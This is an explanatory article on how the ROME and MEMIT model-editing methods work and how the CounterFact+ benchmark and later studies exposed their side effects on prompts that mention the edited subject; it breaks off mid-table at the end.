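# CounterFact+ and the side effects of ROME and MEMIT model edits

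## How ROME and MEMIT edit a fact, and how side effects were first measured (2022)

Model editing changes what a trained language model outputs about a particular fact by altering its weights (the numbers learned in training), without retraining it. Models pick up false statements from their training text, and true ones go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a few answers is expensive, so from around 2020 researchers looked for ways to write a new fact into the weights directly. In 2022, a group of researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion published two of the best-known methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer). Both are locate-and-edit methods, which first search for the place in the network that processes a fact and then rewrite the weights there.

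Researchers in this field write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Louvre, is located in, Paris). An edit replaces the true object, here Paris, with an edited object such as Rome. Most experiments install falsehoods on purpose, because a model that places the Louvre in Rome after an edit is unlikely to have learned that in training. The edit should hold when someone rewords the question. It should also be specific, meaning that it leaves the model's other answers unchanged. In 2023, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, by Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, showed that when the prompt mentions the edited fact, ROME and MEMIT edits are much less specific than the 2022 tests had suggested. Those tests missed the problem because of how the edits work.

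### The parts of a transformer

A GPT-style model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good model gives "Seattle" a high probability. These models are transformers, a network design that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J has six billion parameters and 28 layers.

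Each token keeps a running state, and every layer adds to that state instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. For one token at layer l:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's state after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of attention, and m(l) is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP works on one token at a time. In the MLP, one matrix expands the state into a longer vector, a nonlinear function damps some of its entries, and a second matrix shrinks the result back to the original size. The model makes its prediction from the final state of the last token.

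Information in these models flows only forward, so the text after the word "Louvre" does not affect the state at that word.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a procedure they called causal tracing to find where a fact enters this computation. They ran the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, they ran the model normally and recorded every state. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" to hide the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" fell. The third run repeated the second but restored one recorded state, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that state carried information the answer needs.

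Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the MLPs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention recovered 1.6, but both figures come from restoring ten layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP made almost no difference. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, which ROME relies on because it edits only one of them.

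### The ROME update

ROME treats W, the second MLP matrix of one layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL), as a memory. The vector that enters W is a key, and the vector that comes out is its value. On this view, training set W so that WK is as close as possible to V, where the columns of K are the keys already in the memory and the columns of V are their values. An edit adds one more key-value pair, k* and v*.

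The editor first computes the key, k*, a vector that represents the subject in any context. It runs the model on a set of short random texts that each end in the subject's name, records the vector entering W at the name's last token, and averages these vectors.

The editor next finds the value, a vector v* that makes the model produce the edited object when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. It searches for v* by gradient descent with the weights frozen, minimising a loss with two terms. The first is the negative log probability of the edited object after the edit prompt, averaged over random prefixes. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the model's predictions before and after the substitution on a prompt of the form "{subject} is a". This term is meant to preserve what the model predicts the subject is,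 for example that the Space Needle is a tower, when the edit changes its location to Paris.

The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W' is the edited matrix. C = KKᵀ describes which directions the existing keys occupy. The true K is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C, up to a scale factor that cancels out, from 100,000 keys that the model produced on Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The numerator of Λ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W currently returns for k*. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that W'k* equals v* exactly.

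The formula gives the W' that keeps W'K as close to V as possible, in the least-squares sense, subject to W'k* = v*. The old matrix satisfied WC = VKᵀ. With the constraint, the new one must satisfy W'C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W' − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update. The update is a column times a row, so it has rank one, hence the name. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

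For specificity, what matters is how the edit treats every other key k. The same formula gives the answer:

W'k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The edit pushes every output in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the key. In a two-dimensional example, let C and W both be the identity matrix, and let k* = (1, 0). The fraction on the right is then the first coordinate of k, and the subject's old value is (1, 0). If the new value v* is (0, 1), the gap is (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends k* to (0, 1). Another subject has the key (0.1, 0.995), almost at a right angle to the first. Its output changes from (0.1, 0.995) to (0, 1.095), a shift of (−0.1, 0.1), which is a tenth of the full change. Real keys have thousands of coordinates, which leaves more room for subjects to lie far apart, and C⁻¹ steers the update away from directions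 that ordinary text uses heavily. The edit should therefore barely change the outputs for other subjects.

The subject's own token is another matter. Wherever the name occurs, its last token produces a key close to k*, and W' returns something close to v*, which is the whole change. Because information flows only forward, no text after the name can alter this. Suppose a prompt mentions the Louvre in its first sentence and in its second asks where Obama was born. The value that encodes "Rome" is in the residual stream at "Louvre" all the same, and attention at every later token can read it. Nothing in the construction prevents that. The key identifies the subject but not the relation, and the loss that shaped v* includes no prompt that names the subject and then turns to something else. Whether later tokens do pick the value up is a question for experiment, and the 2022 evaluations left it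 open. (Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues later called edits that intrude in this way "loud facts".)

### MEMIT and FT-L

ROME was designed to edit one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands with MEMIT, which spreads the change over all the layers that causal tracing had identified, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, MEMIT finds a vector to add to the subject's state at the last of these layers so that the model produces the edited object. On GPT-J, this vector can be at most three quarters as long as the original state. MEMIT then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3. That layer's MLP makes a sixth of the required change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest. MEMIT takes new measurements after each step because editing a layer changes the input to the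 layers above it.

Within a layer, MEMIT drops ROME's requirement that the edited matrix produce the new value exactly, so the result is only close to the target. It chooses the matrix that minimizes the total squared error over old and new key-value pairs, and a setting controls how much weight the old pairs get. MEMIT still takes its keys from the subject's last token, so its changes can affect later tokens, as ROME's can.

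As a baseline for both methods, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used FT-L, which they took from the ROME paper, where it is mostly called FT+L. FT-L is ordinary fine-tuning by gradient descent on the edited statement, but it changes only the MLP weights of one layer and caps how far each weight may move. For GPT-2 XL the cap is 0.0005. FT-L does not depend on any theory of where facts are stored or what a key is. The MEMIT paper compared its method with a different form of fine-tuning, which replaces the hard cap with a soft penalty (weight decay).

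### CounterFact and the Neighbourhood Score

Earlier work had measured specificity with zsRE, a question-answering dataset, by asking the edited model about a randomly chosen fact. Meng and colleagues noticed that this test barely detected damage. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of such questions correctly before any edit, and still answered 23.2% correctly after fine-tuning with no cap on weight changes. They expected damage to appear in facts closely related to the edited one, so they built CounterFact to check for it there. The dataset contains 21,919 records, each with one false fact to install and several sets of prompts for testing the result.

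One record concerns the French actress Danielle Darrieux, whose mother tongue the edit changes from French to English. The edit prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The record supports three main tests:

- **Efficacy**: on the edit prompt itself, does the model now give "English" a higher probability than "French"?
- **Paraphrase**: does it do so on two rewordings? One of them puts an unrelated sentence first and then continues "Danielle Darrieux, a native".
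- **Neighbourhood**: on ten prompts about other people whose mother tongue really is French, such as "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is" and "The native language of Montesquieu is", does "French" still come out ahead of "English"?

The Neighbourhood Score (NS) is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the edited model still gives the true object a higher probability than the edited object. It ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours that share a relation and an object with the edited subject because they reasoned that such subjects lie close to it inside the model, so an edit is more likely to spill over onto them. These prompts were a better test than random questions, but none of the ten contains the name Darrieux. The record has a prompt with unrelated text before her name, but none with an unrelated question after it.

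CounterFact is still in use. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reproduces one of its records, which changes the twin city of Lyon. The examples listed as locality prompts include questions about the twin cities of Los Angeles and Beijing, but none mentions Lyon.

### What the 2022 papers reported

ROME looked like the first method to do well on every CounterFact measure at once. The figures below are percentages for single edits, from 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J.

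| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | fine-tuning, no cap | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | none | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| | fine-tuning, no cap | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| | FT-L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The unedited models set the realistic ceiling for NS, since even they prefer the false object on about a fifth of the neighbourhood prompts. ROME scored 2.7 points below that ceiling on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 points below it on GPT-J. Fine-tuning without a cap severely damaged the models' answers to neighbourhood prompts. FT-L preserved those answers, on GPT-J about as well as ROME did, but its edits failed on roughly half of the paraphrases. Meng and colleagues wrote that ROME "demonstrates both generalization and specificity",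 and took this as evidence that they had understood how the model stores facts as well as where.

The MEMIT figures come from a harder setting, 10,000 edits to the same model. NS on GPT-J fell from 83.5 to 73.7, with efficacy at 98.9 and paraphrase at 88.6. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, NS fell from 81.6 to 70.8. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, GPT-J had an NS of 50.2. Meng and colleagues concluded that MEMIT has "excellent specificity", which is generous for a drop of ten points, though no other method they tried came close at that scale without damaging the model or leaving most of the facts unedited.

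These numbers are a sound measure of how an edit affects prompts about other subjects. A neighbourhood prompt gives the edited matrix a different subject's key, and the algebra already predicts a small change in that case. The ROME paper's most prominent example is of the same kind. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model was given a prompt about the physicist Robert Millikan that did not mention Curie. It still placed Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit, while models edited with two rival methods described him as a medical scientist.

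The ROME paper reported some side effects that its scores missed. After an edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues called this failure "essence drift" and judged it hard to detect with numbers. They also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from edited models. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than FT-L's, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that the paper's automatic fluency measure had not detected.

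## From a hackathon entry to CounterFact+ (November 2022 to July 2023)

The weakness in the Neighbourhood Score was discovered at The Interpretability Hackathon. The AI safety group Apart Research held the event from 11 to 13 November 2022 with Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of transformers. It drew 25 entries, including "Model editing hazards at the example of ROME" by Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Hölscher.

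The team used ROME to edit a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When they then gave it the prompt "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the model continued with "Rome". They called this a "loud fact", meaning that the new association was so strong that any mention of the Louvre brought up Rome. Fine-tuned models seemed to have the same problem, though less often. The ROME paper's specificity score could not detect the problem, so the team proposed a harder measure, Specificity+, which they predicted would detect it.

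They also checked whether an edit carries over to facts that follow from it. After an edit that made Trump Michelle Obama's husband, the model did not name her as his wife. After the Louvre edit, it did not place the Louvre in Italy, even though the same edit changed Obama's birthplace, which it should have left alone. These results are a few unscored examples from one weekend.

Nanda, who judged the entries with Apart's Esben Kran, called the project "a clever minimal example of finding a hole in the ROME paper's metrics". Nanda found model editing in general "pretty sketchy", saying that it is much easier to overfit a model to one task, and break its behaviour elsewhere, than to edit it cleanly. But Nanda thought ROME's metrics were better than those in other editing papers.

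Kran, Konstas and Barez then joined Hoelscher-Obermaier and Persson to turn the entry into a paper, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. The five published it in July 2023 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper opens with the Louvre edit, made with ROME in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). When the prompt mentions the Louvre, the edited model completes "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The mention also raises the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". The highest logit is much larger than before the edit, which suggests the edit does more than swap "Paris" for "Rome".

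### How CounterFact+ changes the test

The Obama prompt illustrates the flaw but is not in the dataset. To measure the flaw at scale, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues took CounterFact's existing neighbourhood prompts and put the edited statement in front of each one. For the edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, one prompt changes like this:

- **CounterFact**: "The native language of Montesquieu is"
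- **CounterFact+**: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." and then, in the same prompt, "The native language of Montesquieu is"

The right answer is "French" both times. (The paper once mistakenly describes the neighbours as sharing the edited object, English, but its formal definition and dataset sample both use the true object, French.) Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the benchmark dynamic because its prompts depend on the edit being tested.

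The added sentence puts the edited subject back into the prompt, along with the value that the edit installed. The original neighbourhood prompts never trigger that value.

However, the added sentence contains not only the subject's name but also the word "English", which is the wrong answer the test checks for. The hackathon prompt did not contain the word "Rome". A model might therefore answer "English" on CounterFact+ because of the edit or because it has just read the word.

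### What each score can detect

The Neighbourhood Score only records which of two words is ahead. Meng and colleagues had paired it with a second measure, the Neighbourhood Magnitude (NM), which records by how much:

NM = P\*(true object) − P\*(edited object)

Here P\* is a probability in the edited model. To these two, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added the Neighbourhood KL divergence (NKL), which compares the edited model with the unedited one over the whole vocabulary:

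NKL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P\*(w) )

P(w) is the probability that the unedited model gives to w as the next token, P\*(w) is the edited model's probability for it, and the sum runs over every token. NKL is zero if the edit has not changed these probabilities and grows as the two models' predictions differ more.

Suppose the unedited model gives "French" a probability of 0.50 after the Montesquieu prompt and "English" 0.10. If an edit changes these to 0.35 and 0.30, "French" is still ahead and NS shows no damage, but NM falls from 0.40 to 0.05. If the edit instead leaves both probabilities unchanged and raises "Latin" from 0.01 to 0.20 by lowering those of other words, NM stays the same and only NKL rises. The "Vatican" effect in the Louvre example is this kind of change. However, NKL does not measure whether a change matters. It rises for a shift between two equally sensible continuations just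 as it does for a shift towards a false one.

### Results

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested ROME and FT-L on three models and MEMIT on the two larger ones, making one edit at a time. The table gives NS as a fraction. The last column is the drop after editing minus the unedited model's drop.

| Model | Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Drop beyond unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
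| GPT-2 medium | none | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.29 | |
| | FT-L | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| | ROME | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 XL | none | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | |
| | FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| GPT-J | none | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | |
| | FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
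| | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

On CounterFact, a MEMIT edit to GPT-J looks almost harmless, scoring 0.82 against 0.83 for the unedited model. On CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before each prompt, the true object remains more likely than the new one on only 40% of prompts after the same edit. ROME does worse than MEMIT on every model, scoring 0.14 on GPT-2 XL. ROME or MEMIT scores at least as well as FT-L on CounterFact for all three models, but FT-L scores best on CounterFact+ for all three. Sampling error is too small to matter here, since the 99% confidence intervals extend less than 0.01 either side of each score.

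Another group soon got nearly the same numbers. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), a paper on a different way to update models, used the new test on GPT-2 XL with 150 randomly chosen CounterFact records. The unedited model scored 53.7%, FT-L 40.9% and ROME 13.8%.

### How much of the drop comes from the prompt

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+. GPT-J's score falls from 0.83 to 0.63, so the added sentence must be causing errors on its own. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest the cause is recency bias, the tendency of language models to repeat answers that have just appeared in the prompt. ROME's fall from 0.79 to 0.33 therefore overstates the damage done by the edit.

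Subtracting the unedited model's drop gives a fairer estimate. On GPT-J this leaves about 0.05 for FT-L, 0.22 for MEMIT and 0.26 for ROME. The subtraction assumes that the effects of the sentence and the edit are additive, which may not be true, but proportions lead to the same conclusion. With the added sentence, unedited GPT-J loses 24% of its correct answers, while the FT-L models lose 32%, the MEMIT models 51% and the ROME models 58%.

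An edited model's agreement with the added sentence does not seem to be enough on its own to explain a large extra drop. The unedited model treats "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" as false, while an edited model has the same claim in its weights and may therefore rely on it more. But FT-L models also agree with the added sentence, since nearly all of FT-L's edits to GPT-J took hold in the 2022 tests, and their extra drop is small.

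NM and NKL offer further checks. The next table gives NM, and NKL in millionths.

| Model | Method | NM, CounterFact | NM, CounterFact+ | NKL, CounterFact | NKL, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | none | 0.04 | 0.04 | | |
| | FT-L | −0.02 | −0.11 | 14 | 14 |
| | ROME | 0.03 | −0.32 | 1.6 | 25 |
| GPT-2 XL | none | 0.05 | 0.08 | | |
| | FT-L | 0.03 | 0.01 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| | ROME | 0.04 | −0.38 | 1.5 | 33 |
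| | MEMIT | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.29 | 9.0 |
| GPT-J | none | 0.07 | 0.11 | | |
| | FT-L | 0.07 | 0.09 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| | ROME | 0.05 | −0.12 | 3.5 | 18 |
| | MEMIT | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

For unedited GPT-J, the added sentence raises NM from 0.07 to 0.11, even though NS falls. The wrong language becomes more probable than the right one on more prompts, but on average the right one gains more probability. A likely explanation is that the sentence about Darrieux indicates what kind of word should come next, so the model puts more probability on names of languages, including the right one. NM also rises after an FT-L edit. It falls from 0.05 to −0.12 after a ROME edit and from 0.07 to −0.02 after a MEMIT edit, so both edited models now give the edited object more probability on average than the correct one. If the prompt alone were responsible, NM should have risen for them as well.

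NKL deals with the confound more directly because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt. Both models receive the added sentence, so any effect it has equally on both cancels out. On GPT-J, NKL increases between the two tests by a factor of about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for FT-L. MEMIT's factor is large partly because its NKL starts very low. On CounterFact+, MEMIT's NKL is about twice FT-L's, and ROME's is about 3.5 times FT-L's.

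The one exception to the ranking on NKL is GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT still scores slightly better than FT-L on CounterFact+ (9.0 against 9.5, with non-overlapping confidence intervals). The paper's remark that FT-L becomes the best method on the new test therefore does not hold for every model and measure. However, MEMIT has lower NS and NM than FT-L on that model. The two methods disturb the predictions by a similar amount overall, but more of MEMIT's disturbance falls on the two words that decide whether the answer is right.

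None of these checks shows which part of the added sentence triggers the edit. It could be the name "Darrieux", as the algebra of ROME suggests, or the name together with the word "English". The Obama example suggests it is the name, but telling the two possibilities apart requires a test that mentions only the subject.

### The NKL values are too small

A short calculation from the paper's other results shows that its NKL figures cannot be the quantity it defines.

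Pinsker's inequality limits how far probabilities can move for a given KL divergence. If the divergence is D, the absolute changes in probability, added up over all tokens, come to at most √(2D). The gap between "French" and "English" cannot shift by more than that total, so D must be at least half the square of the shift. On CounterFact+, the mean gap is 0.11 for unedited GPT-J and −0.12 after a ROME edit, a shift of 0.23. This gives

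D ≥ 0.23² / 2 ≈ 0.03

The bound also holds for averages over many prompts, because the mean of squared shifts is never smaller than the square of the mean shift. The reported NKL is 0.000018, more than a thousand times smaller than the minimum the bound requires. With a divergence that small, the gap could shift by at most about 0.006.

The bound is not exact for this dataset because some objects are several tokens long, whereas NKL measures the probability of a single next token. But this would explain the discrepancy only if nearly all of the shift came from the later tokens of those objects, which is hard to believe.

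A more likely cause is a software setting. The paper's code repository, *Detecting Edit Failures in LLMs* (Hoelscher-Obermaier et al., 2023), requires PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. PyTorch's documentation warns that its *KLDivLoss* function does not return the true KL divergence by default, because it averages the terms instead of adding them up. For a single prompt, this divides the sum by the vocabulary size, which is roughly 50,000 tokens for GPT-J. Multiplying 0.000018 by 50,000 gives 0.9, a plausible divergence and well above the lower bound. This explanation is a guess, since the paper does not describe how the code combined the terms.

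If it is right, every figure for a given model is too small by the same factor, so the comparisons between methods and between the two tests still hold. The absolute values should not be used, because they would lead a reader to conclude that even a ROME edit hardly changes the model's predictions, which the NS and NM results contradict.

### What FT-L's better score is worth

FT-L scores better than ROME and MEMIT on CounterFact+, but it is not the better editing method. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge that it does much worse than the other two on reworded questions. An edit that often fails to change the answers it should may also be less likely to affect unrelated ones.

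*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* has both sides of this trade-off in one experiment, on the same 150 records:

| Method (GPT-2 XL) | Efficacy | Paraphrase | NS on CounterFact+ | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.3 | 23.7 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| fine-tuning, no cap | 100.0 | 92.0 | 10.5 | 25.8 |
| FT-L | 99.3 | 42.7 | 40.9 | 51.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 95.3 | 13.8 | 32.3 |
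| distillation | 79.3 | 68.0 | 22.8 | 42.2 |

The distillation method trains the model to predict, without the new fact in the prompt, what it would have predicted with the fact there. No method in the table scores well on both paraphrases and neighbours. In 2022, Meng and colleagues compared methods by the harmonic mean of their scores, which falls sharply if any one score is low. When that mean includes the harder neighbourhood test, FT-L overtakes ROME by almost 20 points. Fine-tuning without a cap on weight changes scores even lower than ROME on the neighbours, so the cap, rather than fine-tuning itself, probably protects FT-L.

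In the same paper, distillation did little harm to the model's predictions on unrelated text when tested on two other datasets, which add true information about new people and things. One possible explanation given in the paper is that blatantly false statements do more damage than correct ones. If so, tests based on CounterFact, including CounterFact+, would overstate the side effects of the corrections that people actually want to make. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the other two datasets do not put the new fact in front of their specificity questions.

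### What the 2023 experiments left open

All the results are for single edits. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not test MEMIT on CounterFact+ after the thousands of edits it was built for. The problem could well be worse in practice, since ordinary text is far more likely to mention one of 10,000 edited subjects than a single edited subject. The researchers also did not test dialogue, where an edited subject may come up long before the question it affects.

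The researchers found loud facts by reading individual outputs, then built a benchmark around what they saw. They name this manual reading as the main limitation of their approach because it is slow and does not scale. It also means CounterFact+ covers one kind of failure that people happened to notice, so a good score would not rule out others.

The effect of model size is also unclear, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about it. ROME's NS on CounterFact+ rises from 0.11 on GPT-2 medium to 0.14 on GPT-2 XL and 0.33 on GPT-J, but the unedited models' scores rise too, from 0.46 to 0.52 to 0.63. Once the unedited model's drop is subtracted, little trend remains. ROME's extra drop is 0.32, 0.36 and 0.26 on the three models, and MEMIT's is slightly larger on GPT-J than on GPT-2 XL. The largest of these models has six billion parameters, so the 2023 data give little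 basis for predicting what happens in much bigger ones.

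## Later tests and the search for the cause (2024 to 2026)

Every CounterFact+ prompt contains the wrong answer that the test checks for, so a model that gives this answer may just be copying it from the prompt. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reran the test and added a second one without this problem. They used 1,683 false facts, half from CounterFact and half from a similar dataset about popular Wikipedia entries, and made one edit at a time.

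Wang and colleagues' Distract Neighborhood test is CounterFact+ under another name. Their Relation test asks about another property of the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the prompt is "The color of Eiffel Tower is", and the model passes if it gives the right colour a higher probability than "New York". Some properties should change with an edit. If Carl Bosch becomes a Canadian citizen, a model could reasonably move his birthplace to Canada too, but it should not change his gender. They used GPT-4 to remove questions whose answers might depend on the edit.

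The scores below are percentages of prompts on which the true answer beats the edited object.

| Model | Method | NS | Distract Neighborhood | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | none | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| | ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| | MEMIT | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | none | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| | ROME | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| | MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | none | 80.6 | 58.3 | 83.8 |
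| | ROME | 72.7 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| | MEMIT | 77.5 | 16.2 | 35.2 |

Recency bias cannot explain the drop in the Relation scores, because "New York" does not appear in the prompt. ROME's score on GPT-J still falls further on this test than on Distract Neighborhood, so the subject's name alone is enough to make the model produce the edited object.

But the Relation test asks about the edited subject, so a low score might mean that the edit destroyed other knowledge about the Eiffel Tower, not that it made "New York" too likely an answer. The probabilities suggest that both happened, but mostly the second. After a ROME edit, GPT-J gives the correct answer an average probability of 3.3%, down from 8.8%, and gives the edited object 48.4%. The cleanest test would use prompts like the one from the hackathon, which names the Louvre, leaves out Rome and then asks about Obama, but Wang and colleagues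 did not score any.

### Replications, batches and larger models

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced EVOKE, a benchmark that includes both kinds of test. On its version of CounterFact+, the unedited GPT-J scores 64.8%, compared with 32.6% after editing with ROME, 39.3% with MEMIT and 56.3% with FT-L. All four figures are within about three points of those from 2023. On questions about other properties of the edited subject, the unedited model scores 80.4%, ROME 6.8% and MEMIT 17.7%. FT-L scores 77.1%, but it again fails on more than half of the paraphrases.

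EVOKE also partly answers a question from 2023, whether the problem gets worse when MEMIT makes many edits at once. Zhang and colleagues found only marginal differences between single edits and batches, with a slight decline on most tests as batches grew. However, their prompts mention only the edit under test, so they do not show how often ordinary text would mention one of thousands of edited subjects.

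Using a larger model does not fix the problem. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, ROME's Distract Neighborhood score is 8.8%, the lowest of the three models. Wang and colleagues also tested ROME on TinyLlama (1.1B) and Llama 2 (13B). After subtracting the unedited model's drop between NS and Distract Neighborhood, as in the 2023 comparison, the extra drop is 8 points on TinyLlama, 6 on Llama 2, 7 on Llama 3, 29 on GPT-J and 42 on GPT-NeoX. The model family seems to matter more than the number of parameters. On the Relation test, even the family makes little difference, since ROME lowers every model's score by 60 to 69 points.

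The GPT-NeoX result may partly reflect a poor choice of layer. Wang and colleagues applied ROME at layer 5 of that model, and even the ordinary NS fell by eight points. But MEMIT edited layers 13 to 16 and still scored only 16.2% on Distract Neighborhood.

Recent models show the same failure. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran EVOKE on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. On questions about a different property of the edited subject, MEMIT-edited models ranked the edited object above the right answer in 70% to 75% of cases. The unedited Llama and Mistral models did so in about 2%.

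Ye and colleagues also asked the edited models questions in an ordinary chat format, where the edits looked much better. The questions required the model to combine the new fact with something it already knew, which the Louvre edit had failed to do in 2022. Qwen3.5 9B, edited with ROME, scored 65.8 out of 100 for answers consistent with the new fact, and usually reasoned step by step. This result is encouraging about whether edits carry over to related facts, but it doesn't measure specificity, because Ye and colleagues did not ask the unrelated questions in chat format.

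### How the edited subject draws attention

Attention in each layer consists of several heads. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that token and the earlier ones, and copies information from them in those proportions. The weight a token receives depends partly on its own state. An edit that changes the state at "Eiffel Tower" can therefore change both the information copied from there to later tokens and the weight it receives.

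Wang and colleagues traced the failure in GPT-J edited with ROME. They first ran the edited model on Distract Neighborhood prompts and recorded the outputs of its attention and MLP modules. They then ran the unedited model on the same prompts, replacing some of its outputs with the recorded ones at one token and six neighbouring layers at a time. This method is close to causal tracing in reverse, because they used it to look for the parts of the edited model that can make the unedited model answer wrongly.

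The full edit lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points. Replacing only the MLP outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, as expected near the edited layer. Replacing attention outputs at the last token, in the middle and upper layers, lowered it by up to 3.74 points. These two effects add up to more than the effect of the full edit, as would happen if they were two stages of one process, with the edited MLP writing the new value at the subject and attention later carrying it to the end of the prompt.

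Wang and colleagues then tested whether attention had changed most in the prompts where the model went wrong. They measured how far the last token's attention weights had moved from those of the unedited model, and compared this with the probability of the edited object. The correlation was 0.49 on Distract Neighborhood and 0.62 on Relation. When they looked only at attention to the subject's last token, taking the head with the largest change in each layer, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.53, compared with 0.49 and 0.42 for all other tokens.

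These correlations are moderate, and the differences between them are small. A strong edit might raise both attention and the probability of the edited object without one causing the other. But the size of the edit, measured by how far it moved the subject's state, predicts the errors less well than attention does. Its correlation with the edited object's probability is only 0.01 on Distract Neighborhood and 0.31 on Relation.

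The third experiment is the most convincing because it intervenes on attention directly. Wang and colleagues recorded the unedited model's attention weights on each test prompt and put them into the edited model over ten consecutive layers, leaving the edited MLP weights unchanged. In the best range of layers, the probability of the edited object fell by 54% on one test and 90% on the other, and the correct answer became more probable on both. Restoring only the attention from the last token to the subject's last token had almost the same effect as restoring all the attention weights.

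That last result shows that the subject's name, rather than the word "English", triggers most of the error in CounterFact+. The 2023 experiments had not settled which of the two was responsible.

### Restricting attention during the edit

ROME's search for the new value v\* rewards any vector that makes the edited object more probable, including one that attracts far more attention than the subject normally would. Wang and colleagues proposed a penalty on this, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR). It adds a term to the loss:

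L = L(ROME) + γ Σ KL(A ‖ A\*)

A is a head's pre-edit attention weights at the last token, A\* is the same head's weights with the candidate value in place, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers only heads that attend to the subject more than any head in the same layer did in the unedited model. Penalising every head gave worse edit success and specificity.

| Model | Method | Paraphrase, without → with SADR | Distract Neighborhood | Relation |
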